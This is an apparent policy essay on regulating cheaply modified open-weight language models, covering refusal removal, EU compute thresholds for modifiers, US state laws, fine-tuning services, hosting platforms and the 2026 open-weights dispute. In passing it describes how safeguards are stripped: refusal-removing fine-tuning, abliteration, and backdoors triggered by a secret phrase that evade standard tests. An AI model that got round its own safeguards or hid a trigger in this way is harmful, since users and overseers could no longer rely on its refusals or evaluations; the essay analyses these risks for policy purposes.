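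The case for raising the cost of misuse is weakest for refusals, because once one person has paid to remove them, others can download the altered model. Making refusals ten times as expensive to remove would hardly affect anyone who downloads a finished copy. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, the British nonprofit that made the count, also found that every altered model of this kind failed its safety test. But apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

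Filtering training data is a better defence against people sharing modified models. Removing a filtered model's refusals makes it willing to answer, but as EleutherAI points out in *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the biology study, the model is unlikely to help with something it knows nothing about. Someone could restore the missing knowledge and share the result, but that copy would be useful only for the subjects in the new training data. An attacker with a different aim would have to find other data and train the model again.

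A safeguard has limited value, however expensive it is to undo, if attackers can use an equally capable model that lacks it. Filtering dangerous material out of K3.1 Pro's training data, for example, does little to stop a hacker who can download an equally good model trained on that material. A safeguard therefore adds the most to an attacker's costs when the model it protects is the most capable one available for the dangerous task, or when the developers of all comparable models adopt it.

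## Setting legal thresholds for people who modify models

Safeguards inside released weights add little to the cost of misuse, so lawmakers may prefer to hold the people who modify a model responsible for the result. They would then have to decide how large a modification must be before the modifier takes on a developer's duties. The European Union sets this threshold in training compute. Under its guidelines, a company modifying V4-Flash would reach the threshold at about $1.9 million of chip time, on the assumptions used for the pretraining estimate. The $180 fine-tuning job uses roughly 1/500,000 of the compute needed to reach it.

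### Why laws measure training compute

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. Companies need a simple way to tell whether the rules apply to them. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it would not be feasible to list every task such a model must be able to perform. It chose training compute as a criterion because compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

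A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, whereas a test of ability needs a finished model. Regulators can therefore learn of a large model before its release. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes compute as a useful proxy for ability, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests.

High thresholds spare small developers. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That much compute costs about $225,000 on the assumptions used for V4-Flash. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $22 million, poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU market.

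V4-Flash, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is between the two thresholds. A provider of such a model must normally document it for regulators and companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, and DeepSeek's MIT License appears to qualify. Above the higher threshold, the exemption no longer applies, and the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

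### The European Union's one-third rule

The AI Act mentions that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when the person who fine-tuned it becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

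The Commission made the threshold relative because the same training data requires more compute on a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would therefore allow less additional data for a large model than for a small one. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to involve enough new data to make the original documentation incomplete. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission also expects such a modification to go beyond what the original developer could reasonably have foreseen.

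Some developers don't disclose their training compute. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, one of two fixed values applies:

- a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model is classified as posing systemic risk
- a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model was classified as posing systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the requirements for testing, incident reporting and security.

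In an April 2025 draft, the Commission proposed a much lower threshold. Anyone who used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to modify a model would have counted as a provider, regardless of how much compute the original model took to train, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). This was a third of the 10²² FLOP then proposed as the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission raised that threshold to 10²³ FLOP after a public consultation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

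For V4-Flash, the draft threshold would have been more than 250 times lower than the final one. A company could have crossed it with about 60 billion tokens of LoRA training, costing $7,000 in chip time. Even that is far more training than most fine-tuning involves, but many funded companies could afford it.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without delaying the rules for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The amended Act still has the 10²⁵ threshold (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The one-third rule appears only in the guidelines, which are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

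### Applying the rule to V4-Flash and Composer 2

For V4-Flash, the calculation is:

1. Pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a third is about 8.3 × 10²³.
2. The $180 job, at four operations per active parameter for 30 million tokens, took about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about 530,000 times less.
3. LoRA takes 4 × 13 billion, or 52 billion, operations per token. Reaching the threshold would therefore take about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used for pretraining.

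Full fine-tuning takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a company would reach the threshold at 10.7 trillion tokens. With LoRA, it would reach the threshold at 16 trillion tokens, which would cost $96 million at Together AI's retail price. Few companies have that much suitable text, let alone a reason to train on it.

If DeepSeek had not published the figures needed for the estimate, the lower fixed value of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP could apply. A LoRA job would reach that value after about 640 billion tokens, at a chip cost of around $75,000. A developer can make the threshold 25 times higher for people who modify its model by disclosing the model's size and training data.

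The same test can be applied to the other modifications described earlier:

| Modification | Compute, as a share of the original model's | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-4E, with fewer experts per token | none | no |
| V4-Flash, LoRA on 30 million tokens | 0.00006% | no |
| V3 into R1, if an outsider had done it | at most about 16% | no |
| Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 | about 300% | yes |
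| Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.5 | about 570% | yes |

Making V4-Flash-4E took no training compute, so it could not cross any threshold of this kind.

The R1 figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that DeepSeek's chips ran at their full 16-bit speed throughout. An outside company could therefore have doubled V3's score on the AIME mathematics competition without reaching the one-third threshold. The threshold would not apply to DeepSeek itself. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that further training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes.

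Composer 2 appears to cross the threshold easily, since Cursor put its own share of the total compute at about three quarters and a little over a quarter would have been enough. The guidelines leave some doubt about how to count reinforcement learning. For models without systemic risk, they count only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, which might exclude the compute used to generate attempts. Generating attempts accounts for only about two of the eight operations per parameter in Epoch AI's count for R1. At that ratio, excluding it would lower Cursor's compute from three times that of the original model to no less than about 2.25 times.

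Cursor might also face the stricter rules. Kimi K2.5's estimated compute is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but adding Cursor's training brings the total to between 1.1 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines' discussion of modifiers covers only original models that already pose systemic risk, but an annex requires developers to count the compute behind any existing weights they start from. If that requirement applies to modifiers, Composer 2 passes the threshold. The April draft explicitly included such a rule for modifiers.

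### How estimates decide whether V4-Pro passes 10²⁵

Training V4-Pro, DeepSeek's larger V4 model, took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3% below the threshold for systemic risk. A different method of counting could put it above the threshold.

| Estimate for V4-Pro | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Six operations, 32 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Six operations, 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | no |
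| The same, plus 8% for attention | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Range allowed by a 30% margin of error | 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵ | either |

The 8% is a rough figure for V4-Flash at the shortest text length used in its pretraining. The share for V4-Pro may be lower, but 3.1% would be enough. The Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, so attention should count. However, its simple formula leaves attention out, and its test for when this is acceptable is too lenient. In dense models, developers may ignore attention if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. For a one-million-token input, a twelfth is about 83,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. Yet at this length, attention in V4-Flash takes about twice as many operations as the weights do.

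Post-training also counts towards the threshold. V4-Pro would need another 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach it, about 60 times the rough estimate for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. The guidelines exclude compute spent on the parent models in distillation, such as DeepSeek's specialist models. If DeepSeek had trained one model directly to have the same abilities, all of the compute used to train it would have counted.

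A developer can instead estimate compute from chip time, but the result depends on the assumed utilization. The Commission uses 50% in its examples. Applying 50% to the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 gives 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 1.5 times the estimate from parameters and tokens. The difference exceeds the permitted margin of error. Mistakenly counting total parameters instead of active ones would put even V4-Flash well above the threshold.

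DeepSeek could therefore report V4-Pro as below 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith, while another careful estimator put it above. A developer that does cross the threshold can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law is meant to address, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. For V4-Pro, either decision should depend on what the model can do, since a 3% difference in compute is almost useless for judging danger.

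### Responsibility for a cheap copy in the EU

Most altered models fall far below the one-third mark. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines directly specify who is responsible for these models. It concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the modifier offers the model under its own name or trademark.

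This would be hard to apply to V4-Flash, because DeepSeek could hardly document copies that other people have made on their own computers. Neither the Act nor DeepSeek's licence requires modifiers to tell the original developer what they have changed. Orrick suggests that developers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. But a developer that restricts modification may lose the exemption for open-source models, although the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

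The guidelines also don't specify whether several small modifications are counted together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of their own changes. It is less clear what happens when different people modify a model in turn, each using a tenth of the original compute. After four such modifications, the combined compute exceeds a third of the original, but no one person has used that much.

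When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service, responsibility may depend on who controls the weights. The customer uploads training examples but doesn't hold the modified weights, so the Commission might treat the provider as the one who modified the model.

In theory, a small modification could still make someone a provider, because the one-third compute threshold is only an indication of significant change. Removing a model's refusals might well change its systemic risk significantly. But in its published FAQ, the European Commission describes meeting the threshold as the condition for becoming a provider and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. A person who removes refusals for $12 is therefore unlikely to face a provider's duties.

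### California and New York

State lawmakers in the United States have proposed or adopted higher thresholds than the EU's. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

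Under the assumptions for V4-Flash, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $67 million, so the compute condition was the harder one to meet. If the cost per operation fell by 28% a year, that much compute would cost less than $10 million after almost six years. The dollar condition would then exempt people with modest budgets from the law, even if they could afford the compute.

SB 1047 was clearer than the EU guidelines about cheap modifications. It classed a copy fine-tuned below the threshold as a derivative of the original model. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. A developer publishing a covered model's weights would therefore have had to consider how others could modify it. Governor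 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and focuses on transparency. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

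Counting later modifications toward SB 53's compute threshold prevents a developer from avoiding the law by moving compute from pretraining to post-training. But it doesn't make every hobbyist who alters a large model a frontier developer, because the law defines a developer by the compute that person used or intended to use. On V4-Flash's assumptions, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million to reach. SB 53 also lacks the earlier bill's duty of care for derivatives, so it makes nobody specifically responsible for a cheaply altered copy.

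New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended act largely follows SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold, but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting safety incidents. Like SB 53, it puts the main duties on the large original developer and has no special threshold for light fine-tuning.

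| Rule | Compute at which a modifier takes on a developer's duties | Chip cost on V4-Flash's assumptions | Who is responsible for a cheaply altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for V4-Flash | 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP | $1.9 million | the original provider, by implication |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | $67 million | the original developer |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | $225 million | nobody specifically |

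Training V4-Flash took a fortieth of 10²⁶ operations, so none of the US thresholds would cover it. Even SB 1047's duty of care would not have applied to copies of the model.

### Whether compute measures danger

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Critics of compute thresholds make the same argument about modifications, since a threshold based on compute can miss dangerous changes that are cheap to make.

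The low cost of removing refusals and R1's large gain in ability both support the critics. Another problem is that the EU's relative threshold allows larger modifications to models trained with more compute, which also tend to be more capable. If a developer published the weights of a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could modify it using about eight times GPT-4's entire training compute before reaching the one-third threshold and becoming a provider.

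Fixed thresholds for original models also become outdated. Better training methods let some capable models, such as V4-Flash, stay below the threshold, while growing budgets push more models above it, including some that are no longer near the leading edge. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models (with a range of 10 to 80) would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. These counts exclude models that differ only in their post-training.

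*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pressed the EU to raise the 10²⁵ threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of older models it covers, but it would not bring in efficient newer ones.

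Defenders of high thresholds reply that lower ones would mostly burden people whose modifications are harmless. To cover a $12 job on V4-Flash, which takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, the EU would have to lower its threshold for that model by a factor of about eight million. The lower threshold would also cover Gong and colleagues' journal-prestige models, small companies' customer-service models and many student projects. Since fewer than 2% of the language models counted in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had altered safeguards, most of the paperwork would come from people whose work had nothing to do with removing safeguards.

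No compute threshold can separate removing a model's refusals from teaching it to sort research proposals, because the two take similar amounts of training. People who alter a model for criminal purposes would also be the least likely to report themselves. These points make a convincing case against very low thresholds, but they don't show that high thresholds control dangerous modifications. High thresholds are better suited to deciding which large developers should test and document their models.

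How to treat heavy adaptation is more debatable. The April draft's threshold of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would have excluded almost all light fine-tuning but included a project like R1-Zero, which used about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. A company able to run such a project could probably afford to document it. A threshold near the draft value would still miss cheap removal of safeguards, but it would cover more of the modifications that add substantial new abilities.

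### Capability, intended use and company size

Regulators could instead judge a modified model by what it can do. The AI Act already allows this for original models. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A panel of independent scientists, appointed in June 2026, can alert the Commission to such risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission may also use test scores in future to decide which models count as general-purpose.

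A capability test would detect a change like the one from V3 to R1, but requiring one for every modification would be expensive. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 cost about 24 times as much as the example fine-tuning job. A test could also miss the most common dangerous change, because removing refusals barely alters what a model can do. Regulators would learn more by testing each base model once with its refusals removed.

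Rules based on intended use avoid this problem for ordinary businesses. The AI Act has separate duties for systems used in high-risk areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. Someone who changes a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider, according to CERRE's policy report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The amount of compute doesn't matter here, so a company that spent $180 adapting V4-Flash to screen job applicants could have extensive duties, while one that spent the same amount adapting it to sort research papers would not.

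Intended use is a sensible test when the danger comes from relying on a model's decisions. It works less well for general-purpose models, whose purpose is harder to identify, according to CERRE. Someone who uploads a model that doesn't refuse requests may not state a purpose, and a criminal would hide the real one. The EU has also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027.

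Company size is easier to check than compute. SB 53's revenue threshold reserves the heaviest duties for companies that can afford compliance staff, and applying it doesn't require a compute estimate accurate to within a few percent. But revenue is a poor guide to a model's capabilities, since a young company can publish the weights of a powerful model before earning much from it. A size threshold alone would also exempt nearly every individual who modifies a released model, including those who do it to cause harm.

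## Choosing where to apply control when modification is cheap

Legal duties on modifiers cover almost no one who alters a released model cheaply, so others have to control cheap modification. The candidates are the developer that publishes the weights, the companies that sell fine-tuning or rent out chips, the websites that host altered models, and the governments and businesses that deal with the consequences. The developer has by far the most control, but it gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights.

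### The decision to release weights

Until a model's weights are released, one organisation holds them, and a regulator knows whom to ask about the model. The developer can test the model, postpone the release, or sell access through its own service. After release, nobody knows how many people could alter the model, and most of them have no contact with the developer.

Release is very hard to reverse. If DeepSeek deleted its download page for V4-Flash, the MIT License would still allow anyone with a copy to pass it on. NVIDIA's compressed version and AutoTrust's four-expert version are separate files that DeepSeek doesn't control, and a copy on an external drive would still work offline.

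Developers can't force updates on these copies either. When a provider learns how users trick a hosted model into helping with an attack, it can change the model, and every customer gets the fix. DeepSeek has published newer versions of V4-Flash since April, but anyone who has the April file can keep using it. An attacker would have good reason to do so if a later version had stronger safeguards.

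Developers have good reason to test before release, because they can't undo publication if they find a problem afterwards. A developer that waits three months and finds no problem has lost only three months of use and perhaps some customers, though this comparison doesn't show how long the wait should be.

Some developers have released models in stages. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model in November, after watching for signs of misuse. Sharing weights only with trusted people is less reliable. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly within about a week.

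A developer can also offer the model through its own service for a while before publishing the weights. This shows how customers misuse the unmodified model but reveals little about what it could do after fine-tuning, so the developer has to test modified versions itself. A basic test is cheap (Anthropic's project on GLM-5.3 cost $4,400), but a small developer might not be able to afford one as demanding as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Even a good test covers only the modification methods known at the time, and the weights will still be available when someone invents a better one.

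### Protecting unreleased weights

Keeping weights private prevents outsiders from modifying them only if nobody steals them. A thief can remove the model's refusals as cheaply as someone who downloaded a model legally.

The size of the file gives the developer some protection. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying V4-Flash's 284-gigabyte base model takes about 38 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying would take 2.6 days, giving security staff more time to notice. Customers would still get their answers, because at roughly four bytes per token, the slower connection can carry about 300,000 tokens a second. However, developers also have to move weights between data centres and give researchers access to them, and a thief can exploit either.

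In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of security. It concluded that protecting weights against the most capable attackers, such as leading states' intelligence services, would take much more investment over several years. Besides requiring guards and software, security slows research, because every restriction on access also affects the people building the model.

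Protecting the weights also doesn't stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers. Anthropic has accused companies of collecting those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Theft may do less damage than publication, however, because a government that steals a model has reason to keep it to itself, whereas published weights are available to everyone.

### Hosted fine-tuning services

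A company that fine-tunes models for customers can check each customer's identity, the training examples, the finished model and the requests people later send to it.

Screening all of this need not be expensive. Suppose a service runs 100,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are harmful, and an automatic check catches 90% of the harmful jobs but also flags 1% of the others. Staff would have to review 1,089 jobs, about 8% of them harmful. At $20 per review, this would cost about $22,000 a month, or 22 cents for each job on the service, compared with Together AI's minimum charge of $12 for tuning V4-Flash.

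Ten harmful jobs would still get through in this example, and real ones can be harder to recognise. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful examples can weaken a model's refusals, so the data may contain nothing suspicious. Testing the tuned model catches some of these cases, but a customer can train a model to behave normally unless a request contains a secret phrase, which a standard test would not include.

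Screening also reduces privacy. Qian and colleagues point out that the data for specialised uses such as healthcare and law are often highly confidential. One legal assistant, CoCounsel, used about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers and engineers had refined over six months. Some organisations will not want a provider to inspect such material. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives sensitive data analysis and regulated work as legitimate reasons to use open models.

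Screening works best for closed models, because a rejected customer can't take the weights elsewhere. With an open model such as V4-Flash, a customer rejected by one service can try another or rent a chip. Even a customer who passes the checks can download the adapter from Together AI and run it elsewhere, where Together AI no longer sees the requests.

### Cloud providers

A company that rents out chips sees who is paying, which chips they use and for how long, but usually not what the chips are calculating. The $180 job on V4-Flash takes less than two GPU-hours of arithmetic, so the bill could also be for a student's homework or a company summarising its documents. Even if the provider recognised the job as fine-tuning, it would have to read the training examples to know whether they taught the model to sort research papers or to answer dangerous questions.

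Some people remove safeguards without training the model. Stokel-Walker recounts that in 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small internal part of a model could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part, a technique known as abliteration, makes the model much more likely to answer. A cloud provider that looked only for training runs would miss this technique.

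Governments can more realistically monitor large amounts of computing. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on foreign companies that rent advanced chips remotely. Suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the chips will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

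Here is how some of the jobs described earlier compare with that limit:

| Job | Chips | Time | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on V4-Flash, 30 million tokens | 8 | 13 minutes | no |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 512 | 198 hours | no |
| Pretraining V4-Flash on 750 chips | 750 | 156 days | no |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 54 days | yes |

Under the limit, a company could even pretrain V4-Flash if it could wait five months. Training a leading model would be impractical, because 750 chips would take about 37 years to provide the chip time that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

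The rule still extends US export controls considerably. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside them because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). To comply, chip suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control those customers. These checks concern who the customer is, so they would not affect an American or European who rents one server to alter a model.

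### Platforms that host altered models

Most people who use a model without safeguards download one that someone else has altered. A hosting site can see the uploader's account, the description and the number of downloads, and removing one popular file affects many users.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyberattacks. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still had several other altered models on the site. One was another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other accounts offered models they described as built for offensive hacking, and the creators of one claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging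 Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

The policy is hard to apply partly because it depends on what a model is designed for. Removing a model's refusals makes it answer everything, including requests from professional security testers. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal tool Heretic, says it turns a model into "an answering machine." If Hugging Face judged models by their labels, uploaders could write milder descriptions. Banning every model with weakened refusals would also remove models that people use for research and authorised security tests.

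A clearer prohibition doesn't guarantee enforcement. Hugging Face bans sexual images of people who haven't consented to them. In June 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics asked nine leading image-editing models on the site to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the hosted applications the group audited moderated their output at all. The group also put up its own image-editing application, which recorded requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests in a week, 73% of them sexual.

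These applications run on Hugging Face's own service, so the company could check the pictures before users see them. It cannot check the output of a language model that a user has downloaded. Its weak control over hosted applications therefore looks more like a choice about how much to spend on moderation than a technical limit.

Stricter enforcement would push some uploaders to other sites, and determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but it would still hinder people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that making altered models available "to one and all" through Hugging Face was not helpful. NVIDIA's recent purchase of Hugging Face may make enforcement easier to fund, but it also gives the leading seller of AI chips control over the main site for sharing open models.

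### Laws on harmful use, procurement and public defences

Laws against hacking, fraud and making weapons apply whatever model a person uses and however cheaply they modified it. They put no burden on people with harmless purposes. But the police must find the offender, who may be anonymous or in another country. They usually start looking after the harm has happened, so punishment is a poor response to a biological attack, though a reasonable one to a small fraud.

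Governments can also ban a type of product. The European Commission announced that an EU ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply in December 2026. It applies regardless of how much computing the app's developer used. Such bans suit harms that are easy to define. A ban on dangerous cyber tools would be harder to write because defenders use the same tools.

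Procurement rules give governments influence over businesses that want public contracts. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from US federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Such rules can protect government systems, and suppliers may avoid a banned model altogether rather than maintain two versions of their product. But the rules have no effect on criminals, because criminals don't need federal contracts.

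The last option is to make attacks less likely to succeed. Software companies can fix flaws faster, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen orders, and businesses can limit what an AI model can do on their systems. DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks model files with cryptographic hashes, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if the file changes. It can confirm that DoorDash has the file the developer published, but not that the model is safe.

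These defences work whether attackers use closed models, open models or no AI at all, so they are worth paying for even if developers stop publishing weights. But everyone who might be attacked has to pay for them, including small organisations with no security staff.

### The case against cheaper fine-tuning

In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) make the most developed argument that cheap modification is dangerous. They define risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, where hazard means how severe and widespread the sources of harm are. They claim only that cheaper fine-tuning increases hazard.

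Chan and colleagues' main example is a range of small groups that want to carry out chemical attacks. Cheaper fine-tuning would not change a group's motives, but it may make an attack easier, because a tuned model could guide the group through the difficult steps. Cheaper fine-tuning could also help governments monitor such groups, which would make attacks harder. Chan and colleagues judge that it would help attackers more, so attacking would become worthwhile for more groups.

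That judgement is the weakest step, and they acknowledge that the balance between attack and defence is very uncertain. They also said that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for chemical attacks, so their argument was about later models. Price also matters more for some modifications than for others. Removing refusals is already so cheap that cutting the price from $12 to $1 would enable few additional attackers. Cutting the cost of a run like R1's from $294,000 to $29,000 would let many more groups afford a large gain in ability.

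Chan and colleagues also worry about people sharing the cost of modification. One person can train a model for a language, another can train it for a task, and software can combine the two into a model that performs the task in that language. Twenty separately tuned versions can form 190 pairs. Testing every combination for dangerous abilities would be expensive, and their makers might be anonymous.

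Chan and colleagues conclude that better protections are urgently needed, but they do not call for an end to open release. They take its benefits seriously, noting that researchers who study how models fail need to fine-tune them and that volunteer groups can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The dispute became commercial and political in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had improperly used American models to build it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning companies that do this, as Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

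On July 24, American technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). By August 2 it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI also signed later.

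The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They admit that modified versions of open models "are difficult to trace or reverse," but say a ban is the wrong response. They ask the government to give startups and researchers access to computing, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

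Many signatories would profit from this policy. NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run their own models, and Together AI and Hugging Face provide services for open ones. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the letter supports its claims about security mainly by analogy with open-source software. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can read source code and repair a flaw in it, whereas nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, and releasing a repaired model doesn't replace the altered copies.

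Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." His greatest concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models may increase this risk because safeguards are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. Amodei wrote that banning American businesses from using the models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

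Amodei instead proposed stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but did not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

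Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, was among those who accused it of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors. But Amodei's position is less restrictive than the accusation suggests, and mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic's own models too.

### How the US position has changed

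In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It based this on their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology, such as search engines. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence so that it could act if the risks grew.

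The Trump administration went further in its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which encouraged American companies to publish open models. By the summer of 2026, after Chinese developers had nearly caught up, concern in Washington had shifted to who was publishing open models.

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen's 12 recommendations include banning these models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend a national program to develop American open models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for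 training.

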